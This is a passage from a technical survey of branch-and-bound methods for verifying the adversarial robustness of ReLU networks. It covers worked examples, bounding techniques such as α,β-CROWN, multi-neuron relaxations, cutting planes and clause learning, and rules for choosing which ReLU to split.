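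If ReLU 1 is off, the input to ReLU 2 still ranges from −2 to 0.5, so ReLU 2 can be on or off. The relaxed margin is 5.1 + 5.8x₁ + 0.2x₂, with a minimum of −0.9 at x₁ = x₂ = −1. The bound has not improved, because the whole relaxation error of 0.4 can now be in y₂ instead of being split between y₁ and y₂.

The last split is on ReLU 2. The margin is 5.5 + 5x₁ + x₂ with ReLU 2 on and 5.5 + 6x₁ with it off. Both expressions have a minimum of −0.5, and no open nodes remain.

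| Node | Fixed ReLUs | Lower bound | Margin at the candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −1.5 | −0.5 | split ReLU 3 |
| 2 | 3 off | −0.357 | 0.5 | discard |
| 3 | 3 on | −0.9 | −0.5 | split ReLU 1 |
| 4 | 3 on, 1 on | −0.5 | −0.5 | discard |
| 5 | 3 on, 1 off | −0.9 | −0.5 | split ReLU 2 |
| 6 | 3 on, 1 off, 2 on | −0.5 | −0.5 | discard |
| 7 | 3 on, 1 off, 2 off | −0.5 | −0.5 | discard |

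The smallest margin is exactly −0.5. The search used 7 nodes, 4 of them leaves, whereas the full tree for three ReLUs has 15 nodes and 8 leaves. Discarding node 2 saved the six nodes below it, and the forced mode of ReLU 2 at node 4 saved two more.

The first candidate was already a worst-case input, and the search needed the other six nodes only to prove this. A poor incumbent would have made the proof longer. If the incumbent had been 0.5, the value most PGD runs reach, the search could not have discarded node 2 when it first appeared, because that node's bound of −0.357 is below 0.5.

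### Stopping before the bounds meet

Deciding whether an attack exists can take fewer nodes than finding the exact minimum. Suppose the true class's score were 1 higher everywhere, so that the constant in the margin is 3.5. Every number in the table then rises by 1. The root's lower bound is −0.5 and its candidate has a margin of 0.5, so the root alone doesn't settle whether an attack exists. Splitting on ReLU 3 gives lower bounds of 0.643 and 0.1, both above zero, so three nodes are enough to prove that no attack exists. Finding the exact minimum, 0.5, would still take seven nodes.

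Even when the aim is to find the minimum itself, an approximate value may be good enough. At any moment, the smallest margin lies between the lowest bound among the open nodes and the incumbent. Bunel and colleagues stop when the gap between the two falls below a chosen tolerance. In the example above, the gap is 1 at the root, 0.4 after the first and second splits, and zero after the third. With a tolerance of 0.5, the search would end after three nodes, with a proof that the smallest margin lies between −0.9 and −0.5.

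The lower end of this interval must be the lowest bound among the open nodes, because the worst case could be in any of them. The pseudocode in *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest bound instead, which is not valid in general because one node's bound may not hold for the others.

E-Globe is a verifier built around such a tolerance. It returns an interval containing the smallest margin, and it can stop earlier if the margin's sign is already known. On one hard image, which took a mixed-integer solver more than 2,000 seconds, E-Globe's speed advantage grew rapidly as the tolerance rose from 0.01 to 1. E-Globe found an input close to the worst case in the first few rounds, so the gap between the bounds closed mainly because the lower bound rose. The three-ReLU network showed the same pattern, but a single image is little evidence of how common it is.

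A time limit has a similar effect, except that the user does not choose the final gap. For yes/no questions, the 2025 paper *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* notes that the number of subproblems can grow exponentially, so implementations usually stop after a set time and return an inconclusive answer. Even then, as Wang and colleagues point out, the lowest bound over the unfinished tree is still valid, and it is usually much better than the bound at the root.

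### Earlier solvers as cases of the same loop

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed that Reluplex and Ehlers's program, Planet, also use branch and bound, although they look quite different from a mixed-integer solver. Any branch-and-bound program has to decide which node to take next, how to split it, and how to compute upper and lower bounds, so the programs can be compared on each of these choices.

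Reluplex also fits the branch-and-bound loop, though less obviously, because it seems to spend its time on repairs. These repairs of mismatched ReLU outputs are its search for a candidate with a negative margin, and if they all succeed, the program has found an attack. When it has to repair the same ReLU too often, it branches by splitting that ReLU into its two modes. Its lower bound is a feasibility test. For each unstable ReLU it keeps only the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u, and it discards the node if the resulting linear problem has no solution with a negative margin.

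Planet splits ReLUs the same way but uses the tighter triangle relaxation. On the three-ReLU network, Reluplex's conditions allow y₁ and y₂ to both be 2 and y₃ to be 0.5 at any input, so the root's lower bound would be −4.5, compared with −1.5 under the triangle relaxation. But Planet has no equivalent of Reluplex's repairs. It reports an attack only after it has assigned a mode to every ReLU, and it has no rule for choosing which ReLU to split first.

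The later account by Bunel and colleagues adds two more programs, ReluVal and Neurify.

| Program | What it splits | How it chooses | How it bounds a node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | a ReLU | the one it has repaired most often | linear program with a loose relaxation |
| Planet | a ReLU | no particular rule | linear program with the triangle relaxation |
| ReluVal | the range of one input | influence on the output, from gradients | ranges written as linear functions of the input |
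| Neurify | a ReLU | gradient scores | linear program |

None of the four has a deliberate rule for choosing the next node. Reluplex and Planet go beyond the basic loop by ruling out impossible combinations of modes in the rest of the tree.

ReluVal splits inputs, which fits the loop but changes the proof that the loop ends. One can halve an interval indefinitely, so the number of ReLUs no longer limits the depth of the tree. The search can still reach any positive tolerance because the relaxation tightens as the regions shrink.

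The comparison made it easy to combine the strengths of different programs. Planet, for example, had good relaxations but did not fully recompute the ranges after each split. Bunel and colleagues built a version that did, along with others that split inputs, and report speed-ups of almost two orders of magnitude in some cases. They also found that recomputing every range can take more time than it saves, and that updating only some of the layers is enough on some problems.

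The loop is still the standard design. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes most modern verifiers as combinations of ReLU splitting and fast bounds, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) names α,β-CROWN and Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, as examples. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still presents the algorithm essentially as Bunel and colleagues did. Most progress since then has come from better bounds and better choices of what to split.

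### Turning yes/no verifiers into optimisers

Many of these programs answer only the yes/no question. They can find the smallest margin by bisection, with a new threshold for each run, but each run repeats much of the previous run's work. In the three-ReLU network, the bounds at the root leave an interval of width 1, and narrowing it to less than 0.0001 would take 14 runs.

*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) showed that a small change inside the verifier avoids this. The paper states the problem as a maximisation, which here corresponds to minimising the margin. The splitting stays the same, but the linear program at each node now minimises the margin instead of only checking whether a solution exists. When the search finds a successful attack, it records the margin as the incumbent and continues instead of stopping.

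Their rule for recording an incumbent is stricter than step 3 above. They accept a candidate only if the real network reaches the relaxation's value, which makes the candidate optimal for that node. On the three-ReLU network, this rule would reject the root's candidate, because the relaxation gives −1.5 and the network gives −0.5. The search would then have no incumbent with which to discard node 2 when it first appeared. It would still find the right answer, since the relaxation is exact once every ReLU is fixed, but it would lose some early pruning.

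Strong and colleagues built this optimiser into Marabou and compared it with bisection using ordinary Marabou, and with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues. The test set had 785 problems, each with a two-hour limit. The goal in some was to find the smallest successful perturbation, and in others to find the most extreme output over a fixed set of inputs. The networks were digit classifiers, the 300-ReLU collision-avoidance networks, and small networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. The last three columns show how many problems each method solved.

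| Problem | Total | MIPVerify | Marabou with bisection | Marabou as optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation, digits | 200 | 61 | 29 | 14 |
| Smallest perturbation, collision avoidance | 225 | 138 | 123 | 174 |
| Extreme output, taxiway position | 180 | 180 | 120 | 126 |
| Extreme output, collision avoidance | 180 | 90 | 82 | 97 |

The built-in optimiser solved more problems than bisection in three of the four groups, but only about half as many on the digit classifiers. Strong and colleagues call some of bisection's wins surprising but do not explain them. One possible reason is that bisection starts with half the maximum perturbation size. If it finds an attack there, it does not have to search the full set, where more ReLUs are unstable.

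MIPVerify solved the most problems overall, 469 against 411 for the optimiser, but the optimiser did better on both groups of collision-avoidance problems. Of the 522 problems solved by at least one of the three methods, MIPVerify or the optimiser solved all but three. The two run the same basic search, so the differences must come from how they carry it out, above all how they compute the bounds and choose the splits.

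## How lower bounds are computed and what makes them tight

The number of nodes a search visits depends largely on how tight its lower bounds are. In the three-ReLU example, a bound of −0.5 at the root would have ended the search after one node. The relaxation gave −1.5 there, and the search needed six more nodes to raise the bound to −0.5.

### The triangle relaxation

A stable ReLU is already linear, so all the error comes from the unstable ones. The relaxed mixed-integer encoding confines the output y of an unstable ReLU, whose input z lies between l and u, to the triangle

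y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins two points of the ReLU's graph and never passes below it, because the graph is convex. The error is the vertical gap between the two. For negative z this gap is u(z − l)/(u − l), which grows as z rises. For positive z it is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals

−ul/(u − l).

The largest gap between a ReLU and its linear upper bound is 1 for an input range from −2 to 2, and 0.4 for a range from −2 to 0.5. The gap goes to zero as either end of the range approaches zero, so a ReLU that is almost stable adds little error.

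The three-ReLU network has margin 2.5 − y₁ − y₂ − 6y₃, and its ReLU outputs can reach 2, 2 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic sets all three to their maximum at once, which gives a lower bound of 2.5 − 2 − 2 − 3 = −4.5. No network input achieves this, since y₁ = 2 requires x₁ = 1 and y₃ = 0.5 requires x₁ = −1. The triangles tie each output to its ReLU's input, and so to x₁ and x₂, which raises the bound to −1.5, closer to the true minimum of −0.5.

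### Propagating lines backward

Minimising the margin over the triangles requires solving a linear program with a variable for every unstable ReLU. Faster methods, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, keep just one line per ReLU and work backward from the margin to the input.

We first write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, g₁y₁ + … + gₙyₙ + c. To get a lower bound on the margin, we replace each yⱼ with a lower bound if gⱼ is positive and an upper bound if gⱼ is negative, so that no term gⱼyⱼ increases.

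| ReLU | Coefficient of y | Replacement for y |
|---|---|---|
| always on | any | z |
| always off | any | 0 |
| unstable | negative | u(z − l)/(u − l) |
| unstable | positive | αz, with α between 0 and 1 |

The line αz is a valid lower limit for every α in that range, because it is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Each z is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. We substitute that sum, collect the terms, and repeat the replacement one layer further back, until only the input remains. The result is a single linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the perturbation set:

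m(x′) ≥ g·x′ + c.

The minimum of a linear lower bound g·z + c over a box can be computed without a solver. Moving every pixel of the original input x by ε against the sign of its coefficient gives the minimum, g·x − ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) + c. The corner of the box that attains this minimum is an actual input, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) runs the network on it to look for a better incumbent.

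A network with two hidden layers shows the steps. Let x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, let y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁), and let the margin be

m = 2 − ReLU(y₁ − y₂).

The true minimum margin is 1, because adding x₂ to x₁ can raise the output of a ReLU by at most 1. Interval arithmetic bounds y₁ − y₂ between −1 and 2, which gives a lower bound of 0 on the margin.

The last ReLU has a negative coefficient, so we use its upper line, (2/3)(y₁ − y₂ + 1). This gives

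m ≥ 4/3 − (2/3)y₁ + (2/3)y₂.

Now y₁ has a negative coefficient and y₂ a positive one. We replace y₁ with its upper line, (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2, and y₂ with αx₁:

m ≥ 2/3 − x₂/3 + (2α − 1)x₁/3.

The minimum over the box is (1 − |2α − 1|)/3. This is 1/3 at α = 1/2 but falls to 0 at α = 0 or α = 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic.

### Adjustable slopes

Early versions of the method set each slope α by a fixed rule. Xu and colleagues instead adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound, a technique now called α-CROWN. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound still holds if they stop after a few steps.

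If the ranges l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program over the triangles, which is 1/3 in the example. But the ranges come from backward propagation too, with slopes of their own. Applied to y₁ − y₂ with slope α′, it gives

y₁ − y₂ ≤ 1 + x₂/2 + (1/2 − α′)x₁.

With α′ = 1/2, the right-hand side never exceeds 1.5, so u falls from 2 to 1.5. This flattens the upper line of the last ReLU and raises the bound on the margin from 1/3 to 1/2.

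A linear program cannot make this improvement by itself, because l and u must be fixed numbers; treating them as variables would make the problem non-linear. In a test by Xu and colleagues, the adjusted bounds soon became tighter than those from a linear program built from the initial ranges. A new linear program built from the improved ranges gave slightly tighter bounds still.

This requires many slopes, because each ReLU's range depends on its own set. With L layers of d ReLUs each, the total grows as L²d². Wang and colleagues share one set among all the ReLUs in a layer, which reduces the growth to L²d.

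### Multipliers for the splits

The bound at a node must also use the conditions imposed by the splits. In the earlier example, the margin was 0.5 + ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. With the ReLU fixed on, the lower bound was −0.5 when the condition x ≥ 0 was ignored and 0.5 when it was used.

Wang and colleagues build the condition into the backward pass with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. If a split turns a ReLU on, they subtract βz, and if it turns the ReLU off, they add βz. Either term is zero or negative at every input in the node, so the result is still a valid lower bound. In the example,

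0.5 + x ≥ 0.5 + x − βx = 0.5 + (1 − β)x,

and the minimum over the whole interval is 0.5 − |1 − β|. With β = 0 this is the faulty −0.5, and with β = 1 it is exactly 0.5.

In a deep network the term changes only the coefficient of z before the pass moves on to the previous layer, so a pass with fixed multipliers takes about as long as before. The full bound for a node with perturbation set S is

The lower bound is L = max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 0 of the minimum over x′ in S of g(α, β)·x′ + c(α, β).

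This method is called β-CROWN, and the verifier α,β-CROWN is named after the two sets of parameters. Wang and colleagues proved that, with fixed ranges, the best α and β give a bound equal to the minimum of the linear program that includes the split conditions.

The multipliers also detect infeasible nodes. In the toy network with one input, turning both ReLUs on makes the margin 3 − 2x and requires both x ≤ −0.5 and x ≥ 0.5. With multipliers β + 2 for the first ReLU and β for the second, x cancels and the bound is 4 + β. This bound rises without limit as β grows, which is possible only if no input satisfies the node's constraints. Splitting with these bounds is therefore complete without linear programming.

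### Thousands of nodes at once

Backward propagation consists of the same matrix multiplications at every node, with different ranges, slopes and multipliers, so a graphics processor can handle many nodes in one large batch. The software that trains networks also computes the gradients. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the batch size as thousands of subproblems. Li and colleagues mention tens of thousands when the search splits the input box instead of the ReLUs.

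Linear programming does not fit this pattern because the simplex method moves from one corner of the feasible region to the next, each step depends on the one before, and the path differs for every node. Solvers therefore usually run on CPUs, one node per core.

Wang and colleagues compared the approaches on 100 problems for a small network that classifies CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs in ten classes). Each problem had a one-hour limit. The four searches below use essentially the same branching rule, so they differ mainly in how they compute bounds.

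| Bounding method | Average subproblems | Average time | Subproblems per second | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming over triangles | 1,021 | 2,368 s | 0.4 | 36% |
| Relaxation tighter than the triangle, on a graphics processor | 12,005 | 382 s | 31 | 7% |
| Adjustable slopes, with occasional linear programs | 119,523 | 695 s | 172 | 17% |
| Adjustable slopes and split multipliers | 509,609 | 226 s | 2,254 | 6% |

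The comparison is rough. The first three rows come from the original publications, so the hardware differs, and the linear-programming search has a low count partly because it ran out of time on a third of the problems. But these details are far too small to explain a 5,000-fold difference in speed. Despite its lower speed, the tighter relaxation in the second row left almost as few problems unsolved as β-CROWN, with about one-fortieth as many subproblems.

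For small networks, bounds that are slow to compute can still be worthwhile. On several small MNIST classifiers, Wang and colleagues used 80% of the time budget to tighten some of the ranges with mixed-integer programs before splitting.

### What a split gains

Splitting a ReLU removes its own gap, which can raise the bound by up to −ul/(u − l) times the size of its coefficient. Removing the gap does not raise the bound if the relaxation's minimum lies where the gap is already zero, as with ReLU 3 in the three-ReLU network. Splitting ReLU 3 raised the bound there because it narrowed the ranges of ReLUs 1 and 2, whose largest gaps fell from 1 to 0.4. In a deep network, narrower ranges in one layer also narrow those in the next. If a ReLU's range no longer contains zero, that ReLU becomes stable without being split.

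Recomputing ranges takes time, so many programs recompute only some of them. Ferrari and colleagues leave the ranges unchanged in the layer of the split ReLU and in all earlier layers. That saves a lot of work in a deep network, but in the three-ReLU network, where all the ReLUs share one layer, it would lose the whole gain from the first split. In the version of the problem with the constant 3.5, no attack exists, and proving this takes three nodes with recomputed ranges. If every node uses the root's ranges instead, the node with ReLU 3 on keeps a bound of −0.5, and the proof takes seven nodes.

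### Relaxing several ReLUs together

The root bound of the three-ReLU network cannot exceed −1.5, even with exact ranges and optimal multipliers. The ranges of ReLUs 1 and 2 are already exact at the root. The remaining error arises because each triangle depends on only one ReLU's input. At x₁ = −1, for example, neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ can be positive, so y₁ and y₂ are both zero, but the triangles still allow y₁ + y₂ to be 1. Ferrari and colleagues call this limit the single-neuron convex relaxation barrier.

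An inequality that covers both ReLUs removes the error. Consider y₁ + y₂ − x₁ under each activation pattern of the two:

- with both on, it equals x₁
- with only ReLU 1 on, it equals x₂
- with only ReLU 2 on, it equals −x₂
- with both off, it equals −x₁

None of these exceeds 1, so y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1. The triangles alone gave y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. With the new inequality, the relaxed margin at the root is

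2.5 − (x₁ + 1) − 1.5(1 − x₁) = 0.5x₁,

whose minimum is −0.5. This equals the incumbent, so the search ends after one node instead of seven.

A real network has far too many groups of ReLUs to treat them all this way, and each inequality takes time to find and use. MN-BaB, the verifier of Ferrari and colleagues, computes inequalities for many small groups and enforces them in the backward pass with further multipliers, as β-CROWN does for splits. On a residual network for CIFAR-10, the inequalities reduced the number of subproblems needed to reach a given bound by two to three orders of magnitude, but the time savings were much smaller. With the same branching rule, the inequalities raised the share of 100 images proved safe from 42% to 47% and cut the average time from 247 to 213 seconds. Without any splitting, they raised the share from 30% to 39% but increased the average time from 0.4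 to 13.2 seconds.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, seek a compromise by picking only two or three ReLUs from one layer. They choose them with a score adapted from a branching rule, reasoning that a ReLU worth splitting also has a poor relaxation. They then combine the ReLUs' errors with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, which gives 4 combinations for two ReLUs and 20 for three. To find a valid constant for each combination, they bound the combination under every activation pattern of the chosen ReLUs and keep the weakest bound, much as in the example above. Finally, they use the new inequalities in linear programs to tighten the ranges throughout the network.

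This step was added to Marabou and ran only before the first split, because repeating it at every node would take too long. The test used 344 robustness problems on MNIST classifiers, with a time limit of almost four hours each.

| Bounds before the first split | Solved | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 | 751 s |
| Inequalities for a few chosen ReLUs | 301 | 619 s |
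| Inequalities for nearly all ReLUs | 94 | 4,622 s |

Most of these networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The largest gain was on one of these leaky ReLU networks, where the number of problems solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On the one network that combines ordinary ReLUs with sign and maximum units, the chosen inequalities solved 18 of 36 problems, the same number as DeepPoly. The results are therefore better evidence of how many ReLUs to treat jointly than of how much the method would help on a plain ReLU network.

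### Cutting planes

Mixed-integer solvers have long tightened their relaxations with cutting planes, or cuts. A cut is a linear inequality that holds whenever the binary variables are whole numbers but excludes some of the fractional values that the relaxation allows. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) describes how GCP-CROWN takes cuts from such a solver and enforces them with multipliers on a graphics processor. This works well for small networks, but for large ones the solver may not produce any cuts before time runs out.

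Zhou and colleagues obtain cuts from the search itself, with a method called BICCOS. Suppose the search has proved that a node contains no successful attack. If the node turned on the ReLUs in a set P and turned off those in a set N, then no successful attack has that combination of modes. With a = 1 for on and a = 0 for off, this becomes the linear inequality

(sum of a over P) − (sum of a over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

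where |P| is the number of ReLUs in P. It holds for every successful attack, so the verifier can add it to the relaxation of every other node.

In this form, the cut is useless in the tree that produced it. In the three-ReLU network with the constant 3.5 and the root's ranges, the node with ReLUs 3 and 1 on has a lower bound of 0.5, so the search discards it and derives the cut a₁ + a₃ ≤ 1. Every other open node already satisfies this inequality because it has ReLU 3 or ReLU 1 off.

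BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut by removing some of the fixed ReLUs and recomputing the bound. In the example, we can drop the condition on ReLU 3 because the relaxed margin with only ReLU 1 on is 1 − 0.5x₂, which is still at least 0.5. The cut becomes a₁ ≤ 0, so ReLU 1 must be off in any successful attack. If the branch with ReLU 3 off were still open, the search could fix ReLU 1 as off there without splitting on it.

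BICCOS keeps every split with a positive multiplier, since it contributes to the current bound. Among the rest, it drops the splits that raised the bound least when the search made them, and repeats this until the proof fails. Before the main search, it also briefly grows several shallow trees with different first splits. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others, where the open nodes may not already satisfy it.

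Zhou and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks that included image classifiers with 14 to 32 million weights. The table gives the number of problems proved safe, and the last column gives an upper limit on the number any verifier could prove safe.

| Benchmark | No cuts (β-CROWN) | Cuts from a mixed-integer solver | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 networks | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
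| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, 2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

The solver's cuts helped only on the small networks. BICCOS improved the results in every row, but it solved only a few more problems on the large networks. It helped most clearly on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where it raised the share of images proved safe from 47.5% without cuts to 54.5% (the upper limit was 65%).

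### Learning from discarded nodes

The search can also record the failed combination of choices at a discarded node as a logical clause, such as "ReLUs 1 and 3 are not both on", and use it to rule out or force later choices, as satisfiability solvers do. This clause rules out the same on/off combination as the cut a₁ + a₃ ≤ 1, but the cut also restricts fractional values and can raise a bound early. A clause has an effect only when the search has fixed all or all but one of its ReLUs, though checking it takes almost no time.

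Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, built a verifier called NeuralSAT on this principle. In their worked example, restated as a margin, x₁ ranges from −1 to 1, x₂ from −2 to 2, and

m = 1 + ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The initial lower bound is −1. With the second ReLU off, the margin is at least 1, so NeuralSAT learns that this ReLU must be on in any successful attack. This requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which makes the first ReLU's input at least 0.5, so the first ReLU is on too. With both ReLUs on, the margin is linear and has a minimum of 0.5, which completes the proof.

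On harder problems, NeuralSAT sometimes discards its tree and restarts with different splits, but keeps the clauses it has learned. Restarts make these clauses more useful for the same reason that BICCOS benefits from growing several trees. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems on one difficult benchmark.

Clauses can also carry over from one problem to the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* proves that a clause remains valid if the new problem uses the same network, its perturbation set lies inside the old one, and its definition of a successful attack is no broader. A binary search for the smallest successful ε produces many such pairs of problems. A combination of modes that permits no attack at ε = 0.1 also permits none at 0.05, but the reverse does not hold. The method loads the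 old clauses into a satisfiability solver and calls it at every node. This made verification in Marabou up to 1.9 times faster on three kinds of repeated queries.

All these methods wait for a node to fail before they learn from it. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, gather facts before the search begins. They fix each unstable ReLU first on and then off, run one quick bounding pass for each, and record the consequences:

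- If one mode turns out to be impossible, the ReLU must be in the other.
- If fixing one ReLU makes another stable, they record an implication, such as "if ReLU 1 is on, ReLU 2 is off".
- Every input falls under one of the two modes, so for any other ReLU, the smallest range that covers both results is valid everywhere and may be narrower than the original.

A satisfiability solver then combines the implications and discards nodes whose fixed modes contradict one another before the verifier computes their bounds. The implications also shorten clauses and cuts. If ReLU 1 being on forces ReLU 2 off, then "ReLU 1 on, ReLU 2 off and ReLU 5 on" reduces to "ReLU 1 on and ReLU 5 on". The program may repeat the tests when the search finds new facts that hold for the whole problem, since tighter ranges can reveal further implications.

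Davis and Wu added the method to versions of Marabou and α,β-CROWN that already learned from discarded nodes.

| Verifier and benchmark | Proved safe | Attacks found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, collision avoidance | 99 → 124 | 24 → 24 | 40 → 15 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 → 137 | 27 → 29 | 122 → 85 |
| Marabou, language classifiers | 242 → 266 | 596 → 575 | 238 → 235 |
| α,β-CROWN, three CIFAR-10 networks | 274 → 279 | 264 → 264 | 62 → 57 |
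| α,β-CROWN, Tiny ImageNet | 131 → 135 | 43 → 43 | 26 → 22 |

Marabou proved many more problems safe but found 21 fewer attacks on the language classifiers. Davis and Wu attribute the drop in attacks found to the changed search order, which can delay reaching the node that contains an attack. α,β-CROWN avoids the problem because it runs PGD first, and in these tests PGD found every attack before the search began.

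The gains in α,β-CROWN were small, and time again fell proportionally less than the number of nodes. On the largest of the three CIFAR-10 networks, the average number of nodes fell by 71%, from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average proof time fell by only 10%, from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

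## Which ReLU to split next

As the optimality proof showed, the order of the splits does not affect the answer, only the number of nodes the search needs. The three-ReLU network shows the difference in the version where no attack exists:

m = 3.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 6·ReLU(−x₁ − 0.5).

Splitting ReLU 3 first raises the lower bound from −0.5 to 0.643 in one child node and 0.1 in the other, which completes the proof in three nodes, as before. If we split ReLU 1 first, the bound rises to 0.5 when it is on but stays at −0.5 when it is off. The second case needs another split, so the proof takes five nodes. By symmetry, splitting ReLU 2 first also takes five.

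Two extra nodes hardly matter here, but a poor split near the root of a large tree can double the work, because the search must repeat the same proof if both new nodes are as hard as the old one.

### Why the best choice is hard to compute

An ideal rule would pick the split that leaves the smallest tree, but finding out how large each tree is means building it. A more modest goal is to choose a fixed number of first-layer ReLUs to split at once so that the linear-programming bound is as tight as possible. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* that even this is NP-hard. They reduce from the known hard problem of choosing K sets from a collection so that their union is as small as possible. The ReLUs left unsplit correspond to the chosen sets, since each adds some relaxation error and the errors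 overlap.

A solver can find the single ReLU whose split gives the best bound by trying them all, but choosing many ReLUs together is hard.

For networks with one hidden layer, Anderson and colleagues propose a rule that needs no trials. If g is the coefficient of a ReLU's output in the margin, they split the ReLU with the largest value of

max(−g, 0) · (−ul/(u − l)).

This is the largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line, multiplied by the ReLU's weight in the margin. In the example, it equals 1 for ReLUs 1 and 2 and 2.25 for ReLU 3, so the rule makes the right choice. However, the rule minimises a bound on the remaining error rather than the error itself, and that bound relies on the relaxation and the real network reaching their minima at the same input.

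### Splitting an input instead

The search can also halve the input box along one dimension. In the example, halving the range of x₁ gives bounds of −0.17 and 0.83 for the two halves, and halving the left one again completes the proof in five nodes. An input split narrows the ranges in every layer and never creates an infeasible node. But it makes a ReLU linear only if the narrower range of that ReLU's input no longer crosses zero.

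Bunel and colleagues tested two rules for choosing which side of the input box to cut. One cuts the longest side, and the other uses a fast backward pass to estimate the bounds of both halves for each input, then picks the input for which the lower of the two bounds is highest. On 188 problems for the collision-avoidance networks, which have only 5 inputs, the second rule solved 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two hours. On a subset of 20 problems, the second rule needed about a tenth as many nodes as cutting the longest side. A search that split the first unstable ReLU it came to did only slightly worse than cutting the longest side, so much of the gain came from choosing the side well.

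Images have far more inputs, so halving each of 784 pixels once would produce 2^784 boxes, and a single pixel usually has little effect on the margin. A ReLU split cuts the box along a plane that can involve many pixels. On a digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, input splitting solved a few easy problems but did much worse than a mixed-integer solver, while a good ReLU-splitting rule did better than the solver.

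The number of inputs is a useful but imperfect guide to whether to split inputs or ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues also built small artificial networks with 5 to 25 inputs in which the ReLUs of each layer receive strongly correlated inputs. Input splitting was the worst method on these networks.

### Strong branching

Strong branching tries every candidate split, computes the bounds of both new nodes, and keeps the split with the best result. A common measure of a split is the lower of its two bounds, since the node with that bound will probably need more work. In the example, this measure is 0.1 for ReLU 3 and −0.5 for the other two.

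Strong branching comes from integer programming, where it tends to produce small trees, but it is too slow for neural networks. Bunel and colleagues report that one linear program for a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs takes more than two seconds. With 100 unstable ReLUs, choosing a single split would require 200 of these programs, two per ReLU, and take nearly seven minutes. Most practical rules therefore approximate the choice strong branching would make.

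### BaBSR: an estimate from one backward pass

Bunel and colleagues estimate the gain from every ReLU split with a single backward pass through the network. Their rule, BaBSR, uses the coefficient g that the pass assigns to the ReLU's output, the ReLU's bias b, and the slope r = u/(u − l) of its upper line. The score is

s = | min(−r·g·b, (1 − r)·g·b) + max(−g, 0)·(−ul/(u − l)) |.

The relaxation includes a fraction r of the bias in the bound. Turning the ReLU off removes the bias, and turning it on includes the bias in full. The two terms inside the minimum are the resulting changes in the bound. The last term is the relaxation error that either choice removes, the same quantity that Anderson and colleagues use. In the example, ReLUs 1 and 2 have no bias and score 1. For ReLU 3, g = −6, b = −0.5 and r = 0.25, so the score is |−0.75 + 2.25| = 1.5. BaBSR therefore also splits ReLU 3.

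BaBSR's score is fast to compute because it ignores how a split changes the coefficients in earlier layers and the ranges of other ReLUs. In convolutional networks, BaBSR at first avoids the layer whose weight matrix has the most zeros, because splits there rarely help. When all the scores are close to zero, it chooses at random.

On the 4,804-ReLU classifier, BaBSR beat a mixed-integer solver at every level of difficulty. On the smaller, 1,226-ReLU version, it did much better than the solver on easy problems but slightly worse on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's estimates become unreliable after many splits. Linear programs for the larger network take so long that the search ran out of time before making that many splits.

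BaBSR also did badly on the artificial networks with correlated ReLUs. Fixing one ReLU in these networks changes the ranges of many others, and in the extreme case fixes them too, so a score that holds everything else constant is of little use.

### Filtered smart branching

A natural compromise is to use the estimate to draw up a shortlist and then test the candidates on it. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, call this filtered smart branching, or FSB:

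1. Compute two scores for every unstable ReLU: a variant of the BaBSR score, and the error term alone.
2. From each layer, take the ReLU that is best on each score.
3. For each of these candidates, compute the bounds of both new nodes with a fast backward pass.
4. Split the candidate for which the lower of the two bounds is highest.

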